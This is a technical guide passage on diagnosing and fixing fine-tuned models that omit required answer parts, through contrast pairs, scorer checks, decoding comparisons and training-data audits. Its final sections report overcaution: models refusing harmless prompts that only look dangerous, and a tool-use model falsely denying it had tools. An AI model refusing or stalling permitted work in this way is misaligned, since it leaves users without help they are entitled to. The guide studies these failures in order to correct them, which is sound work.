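A *contrast pair* is two nearly identical inputs that require different forms of answer. One customer might write, "My scheduled report comes out in the wrong color," and another, "My scheduled backup runs at the wrong hour." The first customer will see whether the fix worked as soon as the report opens, but the second won't, so only the second answer needs a verification step.

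The model gets credit for a pair only if it uses the right form both times. Single answers are too easy to get right, since a model that always gives the same form, whether short or full, is right on half of them. That model gets 0% of the pairs, while one that chose at random would get 25%.

If the model's two answers were independent, with presence recall *r* and false-addition rate *f*, we would expect it to get *r*(1 − *f*) of the pairs right. For model C that is 0.70 × 0.97, or 68%. If it gets only 45 out of 100, it is probably relying on a cue that the two messages in a pair share. The assistant that looks only for "scheduled" would get none of the pairs above right, even though its recall in the main test is 60%. So the pairs should keep the most obvious cues constant and change only the fact that determines the form.

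ArgGYM includes two matched tasks that show how much an average score can hide. In both, the model starts with the same set of arguments and must add something that makes the opposing claim win. In one, the model may also add strict rules, which allow no exceptions. These rules make shorter solutions possible, and the scorer accepts only answers up to twice the length of the shortest known solution.

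| Qwen3.8-27B | No strict rules | Strict rules allowed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 25.8% | 50.8% | 38.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort | 42.5% | 11.7% | 27.1% |

The average fell by 11 points, but one task improved by 17 points while the other got worse by 39. At the highest effort, the model solved both versions in at most 11.7% of the pairs. The change in the length limit may have caused part of the drop, so this pair isolates a single cause less cleanly than the two support messages do.

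### Step 7: Set release limits

Before training, the company decides the minimum scores a model needs for release. These must also cover answers in the common form, since the easiest way to raise presence recall is to add the component to every answer.

| Measure | Limit | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Presence recall of the verification step | At least 80% | 70% |
| False-addition rate of the step | At most 5% | 3% |
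| Content accuracy of the step | At least 90% | 90% |
| Contrast pairs with both forms right | At least 70% | 45% |
| Right form on short-form messages | At least 95% | 96% |

Model C fails on presence recall and on the pairs, despite a weighted headline figure of 93.2%.

The company can set these numbers partly by comparing the harm from each type of error. We again assume that a missing step does three times as much harm as an unnecessary one. In 1,000 real messages, a model with recall *r* prevents 300*r* units of harm compared with model A, and causes 900*f* units by adding steps where they don't belong. It is an improvement only if *f* is less than *r*/3. At 70% recall, the harm prevented would equal the harm caused at a false-addition rate of about 23%, so a limit of 5% leaves a wide margin.

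The company also has to decide how sure it wants to be. A model must include the step in at least 170 of the 200 full-form cases, or 85%, to show with 95% confidence that its recall is above 80%. It can make at most 8 false additions in 300 to show with the same confidence that their rate is below 5%. Model C made 9, or 3%, so it narrowly misses that standard.

Setting targets in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for a round of reinforcement learning meant to repair three faults in one of their fine-tuned models. Two of the faults almost disappeared. The third was a failure to follow explicit instructions to think in English. The model improved by 9.1 points on this but fell short of the target, and they reported it as a miss.

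The cases used for the release decision should be separate from those used to choose training data or pick a checkpoint. Deveci and colleagues had used results from their main benchmark to decide what to train on, so they judged the trained model mainly on 1,440 fresh problems.

Repeating the training shows how much a result depends on chance, which adding test cases can't do. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The average score ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%, and the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Testing one trained model is enough to decide whether to release that model, but the company would have to repeat the training several times to claim that a new training method fixes the default.

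### Checking the scorer

A faulty scorer can produce a convincing result that is entirely wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos told models to end with a line such as "The answer is B", but their scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model chose B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the scorer recorded D. In one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, because models lost more points when they explained more. The advantage disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first.

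They also recommend reporting how often that line is missing. One of their models, based on GPT-OSS-20B, left it out of 35% of its math answers. Its accuracy was 74.6% on all the math answers but 92.2% on those with the line, close to the original model's overall 90.7%. The comparison is approximate because the answers with the line may have been to easier questions. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent loss in math came from the form of the answers.

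Their other scorer faults were less dramatic but just as easy to miss:

- Greek writes 114,200 as "114.200", which the scorer read as 114.2. It marked five correct answers wrong, out of 1,100 math questions.
- A default setting turned off the reasoning mode they meant to test. The share of answers without the requested line came out at 1.1% instead of 24%, and they noticed only because they had rerun a model with a known result.
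- A bug left a stray marker at the start of some answers, and a model judge failed the answers because of it. After the researchers fixed the bug, an apparent loss in language quality turned into a gain.

A few simple checks would catch most faults like these. The human reference answers should get full marks, and a stock short answer given to every message should get a presence recall of 0% for the verification step. The company can also write a dozen awkward answers by hand, including one with the step in an unusual place and one that mentions verification without including the step, and confirm that the scorer scores each one correctly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a similar check, in which every model judge first scored 30 invented items that were clearly good or clearly bad.

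#### Model judges

Simple code can detect a link, but deciding whether a sentence is a real verification step usually takes a person or a model judge. Fox and colleagues found that model judges often miss omissions, so the company should compare its judge's scores with human scores for each component.

Yes-or-no questions seem to work better than finer scales. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared three model judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 judgments about whether a report met a criterion. All three agreed with the labels more when they chose between "covered" and "not covered" than when they had three options. The judgments came from only 12 reports, so they should not be treated as 3,695 independent observations.

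Raw agreement can be misleading when a component is rare. If two judges each mark a random 10% of answers as containing a step, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The two random judges have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

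*Autorubric* (2026) reports the agreement (kappa) between two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,793 pairs of verdicts about research reports. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 depending on the importance of the criterion. It was highest (0.65) for reports from the weakest of the three systems and lowest (0.40) for reports from the best, whose kappa on the most important criteria was only 0.31. A judge that works well on an early version of a model may therefore do worse as the model improves, so the check is worth repeating on the final candidate.

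Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying the scoring instructions without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

The most useful check is to have people label whether each answer in a sample contains the component, then measure the judge's error rate separately for answers with and without it. Suppose the judge detects 95% of real verification steps but also reports a step in 10% of the answers that have none. A presence recall of 70% would be measured as 69.5%, which is nearly correct. But a false-addition rate of 3% would be measured as 12.6%, and model A, which never writes the step, would appear to write it 10% of the time.

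### Testing in the deployed format

The test should use the same prompt template, output format and decoding settings as the finished product, because a model's defaults can change with any of them. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models open questions such as "Name a tree", both in plain chat and with a request to reply in JSON. He then took 144 cases in which a model kept giving its own unusual answer in chat and repeated each question 20 times in both formats. The JSON request significantly changed the answers in 76 cases (53%). It also created new defaults. For example, when asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON.

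Every answer in that study was acceptable, so it doesn't show that JSON makes models leave out required parts. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) is closer to the company's situation because it covers fine-tuned models. It reports over 280 experiments on extracting information from text. In some, changing only the output format shifted the F1 score by more than 40%, and no format was best throughout.

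If the product forces the model's output to fit a schema, the test should too. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that forcing a schema made every output from five small models valid, but it classes a missing call as a failure that a schema can't repair. Forcing the structure can also turn a visible fault into an omission. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 4 12B often closed a group of records too early and put the remaining records in the wrong place. When they forced the correct nesting, these errors stopped, but most of the affected outputs then lacked an entire top-level group. Those outputs had the right structure, so only a check for each required record would have caught the omission.

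## Finding the cause before choosing a remedy

Model C left out the verification step in 60 of the 200 test messages that needed it. The company should find out why before changing anything, because four different causes can produce the same omission. The model may be unable to write the step. It may be able to write the step but give too little probability to starting it. The message may not show that the customer needs the step. Or the model may give the step a fair probability, but greedy decoding never selects it because another continuation is more likely.

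It also helps to rule out a simple technical fault. Gringras (2026) put clinical questions to six models in *IatroBench* and found that GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the questions written as if by doctors. Of 86 empty outputs, 85 had hit the 2,048-token limit. A higher limit might have fixed most of them, while new training data would not have addressed the cause.

### Start the answer in the rare form

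To test whether the model can write the missing verification step, the company can take the 60 failed answers, keep each one up to the link, add an opening such as "To check the result," and let the model continue. If 50 of the 60 continuations are correct verification steps, the model can usually write what it left out. If only 10 are correct, getting it to start the step more often would mostly produce bad steps. The opening has to be neutral, since "Open the backup log and" would reveal part of the answer.

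*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) ran a version of this test on models that turn a conversation into a database query. Some queries left out a condition the user had stated. For each omission, the researchers supplied the name of the missing condition and checked whether the model then favored the right value over the strongest alternative. They also applied a simple classifier to the model's internal state just before it wrote the query, to estimate whether that state marked the condition as active.

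Qwen-7B's 687 omissions had no single cause:

| What the two measurements showed | Omissions |
|---|---|
| The internal state did not mark the condition as active | 230 |
| Condition active, but the model favored a wrong value | 38 |
| Condition active and no wrong value favored, yet the query omitted it | 197 |
| Unclear | 222 |

The 197 cases are the clearest examples of a model not using an ability it has. Supplying the name also made the value much easier to read from the model's internal state. Across eight models, a classifier's accuracy in recovering the value rose from 18–31% just before the name to 62–94% just after. So measuring a model's state before it chooses a form of answer can underestimate what it could write afterward.

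A forced start can mislead. In *Scrouting*, Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to search a code repository and report which files a bug involved. If the model used up its turns without reporting, an extra step forced it to report. The forced reports named 50% of the relevant files on average, compared with 59% for spontaneous ones. Harder tasks probably explain part of that gap. But among reports that claimed to have reproduced the bug, the claim was correct in only 9% of forced reports, compared with 22% of spontaneous ones. A model forced to produce a step may invent its content, so the company has to score forced steps for correctness as well as presence.

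In the other direction, a model may abandon the opening and drift back toward its usual behavior, sometimes with a phrase like "Wait, let me reconsider". *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this prefill resistance. Someone should read the failures before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

If the company can't supply an opening, it can change the request. Gringras wrote 22 pairs of clinical scenarios, with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, about a patient running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, Claude Opus included a tapering schedule in all five graded answers to the doctor and in none to the patient. Llama 4 did poorly with both versions, so we can't tell whether it was withholding a better answer or was unable to give one. The two versions in each pair also differed in wording and clinical detail, and the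 scores depended heavily on the judge. Opus had graded its own answers, and a separate judge found a gap between the versions of only 0.06 points for Opus (on a scale from 0 to 4) and 0.83 for Llama 4.

### Read the probability at the form decision

After giving the link, the support assistant either adds a verification step or leaves it out. The company can let the model write its answer up to that point, then add up the probabilities of all the next tokens that could begin a verification step. It needs to do this both for messages that call for the step and for messages that don't, because the difference between the two groups shows whether the model's choice depends on the message at all.

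| Probability when the step is required | Probability when it is not | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | The model hardly ever starts the step |
| 10% | 10% | It learned the overall frequency but not when the step belongs |
| 40% | 5% | It uses some evidence, but greedy decoding still omits the step |
| 90% | 2% | The step should appear, so the decoding or the scorer may be at fault |

Model C's 60 failures are worth examining individually, because an average can hide a mixture. Thirty failures at 45% and thirty at 1% would average 23%, even though none of them is near that figure.

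If a model gives a step low probability but completes it successfully when forced to start it, the model can write the step but seldom does. Sometimes a change in procedure is enough to recover part of the missing content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied five models that left out information users needed for a decision when stored preferences favored short answers. Their answers omitted 23% to 68% of this information. When the models worked out what had to be said before writing the answer, the range fell to 10% to 44%, which was still 7 to 28 percentage points worse than without the stored preferences. A one-line instruction restored less of the content and mostly led the models to admit that something was missing.

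### Compare greedy decoding with sampling

If the probability is 40%, the greedy threshold explained earlier is enough to account for the omission. Sampling can confirm this, and it also works when the decision doesn't depend on a single token, as in models that reason before answering. The company could sample 20 answers for each of the 60 failures at a temperature of 1. If 480 of the 1,200 answers contain the step and the greedy answers never do, decoding is a large part of the problem.

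Mukunda NS and colleagues found an unusually clear case. They ran the same fine-tuned model on 450 held-out tasks with both decoding methods.

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a report | 21% | 72% |
| Relevant files named, per report | 52% | 43% |
| Relevant files named, over all tasks | 11% | 31% |

Sampling produced more than three times as many reports as greedy decoding, though the reports were somewhat worse. The greedy runs lost 24 tasks to timeouts, which explains only a little of the difference. The team had also tried 50 steps of reinforcement learning without improvement, and dropped it once they saw that sampling already recovered the missing reports.

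The effect may have been so large because a search has many turns. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of reporting at each turn. Greedy decoding would never report, but sampling over 40 turns would report in about 70% of searches (1 − 0.97<sup>40</sup>). A support answer has only one such decision, so the company shouldn't expect a gain this large.

A low rate in sampled answers doesn't prove inability either. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave school math problems to PaLM-2 Large, a base model that tended to answer without showing any working. Greedy decoding solved 34.8%, and a majority vote over ten sampled answers solved 40.6%. The researchers then forced each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn, continued greedily, and chose among the results by the model's confidence in its final answer. This solved 63.2%. The model could produce worked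 solutions, but their openings were so improbable that ordinary sampling seldom found them.

Sampling every token also creates errors elsewhere in the answer. Wang and Zhou found that Mistral 7B did worse with a single sampled answer than with greedy decoding (7.5% against 9.9%). *Control the Temperature* (2025) measures this risk token by token and recommends switching between sampling and greedy decoding. For the support assistant, it would be simpler to keep greedy decoding and apply a lower threshold only at the point after the link.

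### Ask people to decide from the input alone

None of these tests show whether the model fails to use the evidence or never receives it. To find out, the company should show people exactly what the model receives, without the staff's answer, and ask them whether the customer needs a verification step.

In the support example, the message always contains enough information. But suppose the staff could also see the customer's account settings when they wrote their answers. One training answer to "My changes aren't saving" might then include a verification step and another might not, for reasons found only in the account record. If knowledgeable people who see only the message match the staff's choices no more often than chance, the message doesn't contain enough information to predict them.

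People may also disagree because the rule is vague. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) describes two data-extraction systems in which reviewers traced problems to how the fields were defined. A more powerful model won't necessarily fix such problems, and the definitions or the prompt may have to change.

#### The best guess without evidence

As with the two response forms earlier, the loss on examples that a model can't tell apart is smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose *n<sub>k</sub>* of *N* such examples have the value *k*, and the model gives that value a probability *p<sub>k</sub>* every time. The average loss is

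$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\log p_k,\qquad \sum_k p_k=1$$

Moving a tiny amount of probability from value *j* to value *k* changes the loss in proportion to *n<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>* − *n<sub>k</sub>*/*p<sub>k</sub>*. At the minimum no such move can help, so this difference must be zero for every pair of values. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts:

$$p_k=\frac{n_k}{N}$$

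If 800 of 1,000 indistinguishable tickets are non-refundable, the best guess is 80% "not refundable" for every ticket, with a loss of 0.50.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "blind guess" and tests it on Llama 2 7B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the model came closer to an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. These questions had definite answers, but the model didn't know them. Missing information in the input would produce the same guess, so the guess alone doesn't identify the cause.

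### Fields that get worse while the total improves

In *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026), the independent researcher Breck Baldwin looked for this problem in models fine-tuned to write JSON. Baldwin computed a separate loss for each grammatical role (the job a piece of text does in the output) rather than one average loss. In `{"refundable": "True"}`, the braces and the colon are structure, "refundable" is a field name, and "True" is a yes/no value. An example on the PyPI page for *slotloss*, Baldwin's free tool for this analysis, shows how much the average can hide.

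| Role | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 5.33 | 0.0002 | −100% |
| Field names | 0.47 | 0.0001 | −100% |
| Values from a fixed list | 0.33 | 0.30 | −9% |
| Yes/no values | 0.46 | 1.05 | +130% |
| Free text | 1.33 | 0.63 | −53% |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.17 | −69% |

Baldwin calls a component "counter-current" if its loss rises during fine-tuning while the total loss falls. The study covered three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two datasets, service dialogues and legal contracts. Total loss fell by 44% to 81%, but loss rose on yes/no values in a flight-booking schema and on values from a fixed list in the contract data.

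As the models got larger, fine-tuning helped less on the yes/no field for whether a ticket was refundable. It cut the field's loss by 55% at 0.5 billion parameters and by only 3% at 7 billion, and it raised the loss by 12% at 32 billion.

Baldwin's explanation is that training rests on a "uniqueness presupposition", the assumption that the input determines the value of every field. Many examples contain no evidence for the value given. From those examples the model can only learn how often each value occurs overall, and the habit of answering by frequency then affects its answers to other inputs.

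If no input contained information about refunds, the overall frequency would be the best available guess, and moving toward it couldn't increase the loss. So fine-tuning can do harm in this way only if it also suppresses evidence that the model used before.

A hypothetical example shows how this could hurt only the larger model. Suppose half the inputs state the refund policy, and 80% of the tickets in each half are non-refundable. Before fine-tuning, the large model assigns the right value a probability of 95% when the policy is stated and 50% when it isn't, for an average loss of 0.37. The small model assigns it 50% throughout, for a loss of 0.69. If fine-tuning makes both models assign 80% to non-refundable and 20% to refundable on every input, both end with a loss of 0.50, which is 28% lower than before for the small model and 34% higher for the large one.

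Overconfidence is another possible explanation. A model that gave "True" and "False" 50% each would have a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the 1.05 in the tool's example. A pull toward the right frequencies can't produce a loss that high, but a model that gave "False" a probability of 99.5% when only 80% of the values were false would have a loss of 1.06. Too many passes over a small dataset could cause this, and slotloss' *Fixing Fine-Tuned JSON* page recommends fewer passes for large models and at least 500 examples instead of 50 to 100. Overconfidence calls for gentler training or more varied data, and ambiguity labels may not cure it.

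The study's evidence is also narrow. All the models came from one family, and the increases appeared in individual schemas. A 12% rise in loss need not reduce accuracy, because it may not change a single greedy answer. Baldwin released the code and data, which makes the results easier to check, but also sells fine-tuning and consulting for this problem. The results are a good reason to measure each field separately, but they are much weaker evidence that the problem is generally worse in larger models.

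### Label unsupported examples as ambiguous

One of Baldwin's remedies adds the value "ambiguous" to the schema and relabels the training examples whose input doesn't support the recorded value, so that the model has a correct answer to learn for them. This lowered the loss on constrained content by 21% to 58% across the three sizes. *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* also reports that it removed the yes/no regression at 7 and 32 billion parameters, although the refund field had still shown a small gain at 7 billion.

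Some of that drop in loss may come from the relabeling itself. If the test examples were relabeled too, the unpredictable ones now have a predictable answer. In the invented case above, a model could learn to write "ambiguous" for half the tickets and bring the loss on those tickets close to zero without getting any better at reading refund policies. Accuracy on the supported examples and how often the model wrongly calls them ambiguous would be more informative.

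Which examples get the label matters a great deal. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random. The first model answered familiar questions and said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. The second said it about as often regardless of how familiar the question was.

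A fallback label in the training data can become the model's default answer. In *The Hard Parts of Fine-Tuning Our First Production Model* (2026), the logistics software company Pallet describes training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which could choose a label meaning "I cannot process this" whenever it was unsure. That label made up about 18% of the training set, more than any other, and the new model learned to choose it too. Validation accuracy stalled at around 84%, then rose above 95% after the team removed the examples with that label. Pallet doesn't say whether the validation set also changed, which could explain some of the rise.

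The stronger model's uncertainty did not reliably indicate which tasks were undecidable, so the company with the support assistant should base its labels on people's judgments of the input. For an ambiguous message, the right training answer might be to ask the customer something, such as whether the change affects anything they can see.

### Abstain when the top two options are close

Baldwin's other remedy needs no training. The system compares the probabilities of the model's two most likely values and abstains if they differ by less than a threshold θ. This improved precision both before and after fine-tuning, with mixed effects on recall. For values that span several tokens, one could average the difference over the tokens, as Wang and Zhou did to measure confidence in an answer.

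Suppose a model fills in the refund field for 100 tickets, and its probabilities are accurate.

| Tickets | Most likely value | Probability | Margin over the other value | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Not refundable | 95% | 0.90 | 38 |
| 10 | Refundable | 90% | 0.80 | 9 |
| 30 | Not refundable | 60% | 0.20 | 18 |
| 20 | Refundable | 55% | 0.10 | 11 |

Without a threshold, the model answers all 100 and gets 76 right. With θ at 0.15 it abstains on the last 20 and gets 65 of 80 right, or 81%. With θ at 0.30 it abstains on 50 and gets 47 of the other 50 right, or 94%. Precision has risen by 18 points, but the number of correct automatic answers has dropped from 76 to 47.

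The threshold should depend on what errors cost. If having a person check a ticket costs one unit and a wrong value costs five, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 20%. With two possible values, that means a top probability below 80%, or a margin below 0.60. In this example, the system would send 50 tickets to a person and make 3 errors, for a total cost of 65 units. If it answered every ticket itself, it would make 24 errors, for a total cost of 120 units.

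The same rule could help the support assistant that relies only on the word "scheduled". When the word appears, the model gives the verification step a probability of 40% and stopping 60%, a margin of 0.20. A threshold of 0.30 would send all 150 such messages to staff, who could add the 60 missing steps. The rule would miss the other 40 messages that need the step, because the model gives it only 4.7% in those messages, a margin of 0.91.

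Margins help only if the top probabilities are close in the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. A model that gives "False" a probability of 99.5% on every ticket never abstains. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested how well the average log-probability of a value extracted from an invoice separated right values from wrong ones. This measure scored 0.705, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-4o could misread a blurry number with high confidence, and when asked for one field at a time, it tended to invent values for missing fields. A classifier trained on several statistics of the token probabilities scored 0.880, and adding evidence from the document itself raised the score to 0.928. The test covered only 267 fields, but the results are a reason to check the margin against known errors before relying on it.

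### From test result to remedy

One model can have several of these causes at once, as Qwen-7B's omissions show. The company should therefore sort its failed cases into the rows below and address the largest group first.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The output stops at the token limit | A setting | Raise the limit and retest |
| The step is wrong even when the answer starts it | The model can't write it | Teach the content, supply the facts in the prompt, or use a stronger model |
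| The forced step is correct and people can tell it belongs, but its probability is low | The model can write it but seldom starts it | Have the model list the required parts first, rebalance the data, or change the loss weights or the reward |
| People can't tell from the input whether the step belongs | The input lacks the evidence, or the rule is vague | Add the missing record, clarify the rule, label the case as ambiguous, or ask the customer |
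| Sampled answers often include the step, but greedy ones don't | Decoding | Lower the threshold at the form decision, or send close cases to a person |

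## Changing the training data: answers cut short and needless refusals

If the support assistant can write a verification step but rarely starts one, the company can try changing the training data. It might drop short-form answers, repeat full-form ones, or write new ones. Before choosing, it needs to check the examples that reach the model, because they can differ from the ones the staff wrote.

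### Auditing the data

The audit is a form table for the training set, built from the final token sequences rather than the original files. Suppose it shows that a length limit cut off 300 of the full-form answers at the link.

| Message requires | Answer ends at the link | Answer includes the step | Answer cut off at the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Full form | 0 | 700 | 300 |

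The damage depends on whether the software adds an end token after cutting an answer. Without an end token, the model learns nothing from the 300 cut answers about what follows the link, and the probability of a verification step after the word "scheduled" falls from 40% to 32%. With an end token, the cut answers become examples of short-form answers to messages that need the full form, and the probability falls to 28%.

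Removing the end token can have the opposite effect. If the software strips it from every answer, the only token that follows a link is the start of a verification step, so the model learns to add that step every time. This can happen when the software uses the end token as padding and leaves padding out of the loss.

Published pipelines contain similar faults. The training data for a small model described in *HobbyLM* (2026) included only the first tool call of each conversation, and the model scored about zero on requests that needed several calls at once. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues had a model write its own refusals of harmful requests and kept those that a second model confirmed. With one attempt per request, they lost 8,009 requests (19.88%), which may have been the hardest ones. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the loss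 to 79.

An audit should also search for stock phrases. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model partly on public examples of tool use. About 780 of the sampled conversations contained phrases like "I don't have access to tools that...". The fine-tuned model answered 374 of 400 simple programming requests without calling a tool, and in 255 of those answers it denied having the tool it had just been given. Its score on one part of a public benchmark fell from 88.0 to 31.4, though it succeeded on 99% of tasks like those in its training data. After the researchers removed 1,751 conversations with stock refusals and limited how many began without a tool call, the benchmark score recovered to 84.8.

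### Dropping, repeating and rewriting examples

For the assistant that relies on the word "scheduled", greedy decoding adds the step only if the training data has fewer than six short answers for every full one. The company could reach a ratio of 5 to 1 in three ways.

| Method | Resulting data (short + full) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop 4,000 short answers | 5,000 + 1,000 | Loses 44% of the short answers, with whatever they teach about the products |
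| Repeat 800 full answers once | 9,000 + 1,800 | The model may memorize their wording |
| Write 800 new full answers | 9,000 + 1,800 | About 133 hours of work at ten minutes each |

In each case, the probability that the step follows "scheduled" rises to 55%, so greedy decoding adds the step whenever the word appears. Using equal numbers of short and full answers would raise the probability to 86% but wouldn't change any greedy answers. It would also require dropping 8,000 short answers or showing the model each full answer nine times per pass, which is 27 times over three passes.

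At that point the model may start to reproduce details that belong to one customer, such as the name of a particular backup log. The company can check for this by comparing the loss on the repeated answers with the loss on full-form answers held out of training. If the first keeps falling while the second rises, the model is memorizing. Giving the full-form answers more weight in the loss has much the same effect and risk as repeating them.

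Dropping or repeating examples changes only how often each form appears in the training data, so it doesn't teach the model which messages need the step. New answers can teach this if the staff write them for messages that need the step but lack the usual cue, or that contain the cue but need only the short form.

Another option is to rewrite existing answers. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with dropping and upweighting examples. The target behavior was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model, to find the examples that most encouraged or discouraged this behavior. One discouraging example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its training answer made a vague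 comparison instead of admitting ignorance.

The researchers then changed 2.5% of the training data in four models. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples moved all four models in the intended direction, and moved them further than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The comparison is somewhat biased toward rewriting, because turning 2.5% of all answers into "I don't know" adds many examples of that behavior, while deleting the same number of ordinary answers adds none. For the company, the obvious answers to rewrite are the 300 that the length limit cut off. If people can't tell which form a message needs, the company should use the ambiguity labels described earlier instead.

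### Answers cut short

Output length was the clearest early case of training data limiting the form of a model's answers. *LongWriter* (2024) tested eight models, and all of them stopped at around 2,000 words even when asked for 10,000 or more. Its experiment with capping the length of training answers shows that a few examples can set such a limit. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added back only 1.9% of the data, or about 3,400 of 180,000 examples, but doubled the length of the longest outputs.

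GPT-4o couldn't write long answers in one go, so the researchers split the task into steps to create long training examples. GPT-4o first planned an article paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then wrote the paragraphs in order, with access to everything it had written so far. This extended its output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000 with almost no change in its overall quality score, although some answers were repetitive. The researchers made 6,000 examples this way, mostly between 2,000 and 10,000 words long, and mixed them with the original 180,000. Models trained on the combined data could write more than 10,000 words.

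*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* reports that 70.9% of the prompts in those 6,000 examples didn't state a length. Others stated one that the answer missed badly, such as a prompt that asked for 50,000 words and got 16,199. Some of the supposedly long answers were refusals. Such examples make long answers more common in the data without teaching the model when to write them. The researchers kept only the 666 examples whose answers were between about 71% and 160% of the requested length, and compared several mixtures on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

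| Training data | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.9 | 85.9 |
| 6,000 long + 6,000 general examples | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| 6,000 long + 180,000 general examples | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| 666 filtered long examples | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 filtered long + about 13,000 general examples | 75.6 | 83.4 |

The filtered examples did better on both scores, even though the model saw each of them four times when it trained on them alone. The number of passes varied between mixtures, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. On another model, the last recipe nearly matched LongWriter's overall score (79.9 against 80.5) with less than 4% of the training. But this recipe started from a model that could already chat, so much of the training was already done, whereas LongWriter started from a base model.

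Writing at length is also easier to teach than writing to a requested length. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for between 16 and 8,192 words. When asked for an exact length, 23 models scored below 60 out of 100, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. The scoring is strict, since an answer 10% too short gets only 61, but many models missed by much more than that, especially on long requests. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current ones.

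The benchmark also included a LongWriter model based on GLM-4-9B. It scored much higher than the ordinary chat version when asked for *at least* a certain length (86.8 against 68.3), but only slightly higher when asked for an exact length (37.4 against 35.2). Its average error in length was larger, at 52% against 40%. The long examples seem to have moved the model's default toward longer answers more than they taught it to adapt to the length requested.

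### Needless refusals

Refusals can spread in the same way from requests that need them to requests that don't. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals made up less than 5% of the data, but the fine-tuned models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, which is too low for the refusal to appear under greedy decoding.

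The researchers explain this by how training on one prompt changes the model's response to another. If *x* is a harmful prompt in the training data and *x′* is some other prompt, then roughly

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\propto K(x',x)$$

Here *K* measures how similarly the model's first output token depends on its parameters for the two prompts. When *K* is large, an update that makes the model more likely to refuse *x* also makes it more likely to refuse *x′*. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, *K* was high between harmful and dangerous-looking prompts. It stayed high throughout ordinary fine-tuning, which did not teach the model to separate the two kinds.

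Training a model on refusals without any harmless examples can make it refuse many harmless requests too. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other questions about politics. They trained it on about 40,000 harmful political requests, all paired with refusals, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data well. Refusals of such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusals rose from 2% to 74%.

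#### Why matched examples beat volume

Suppose the training data contain 100 requests with the word "kill", all harmful and all refused. Adding 20,000 ordinary questions without the word leaves the refusal rate for requests containing "kill" at 100%. Adding 100 harmless requests that contain the word, and answering them, lowers the rate to 50%, so the model has to use the rest of the request to predict whether the answer is a refusal. Real models don't rely on single words, so ordinary questions can still help somewhat, but they do much less to reduce reliance on the misleading cue.

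The same arithmetic may explain why matched examples can make a model less safe. The word "kill" also becomes a weaker reason to refuse harmful requests, so the model may answer some of them until it learns a better cue.

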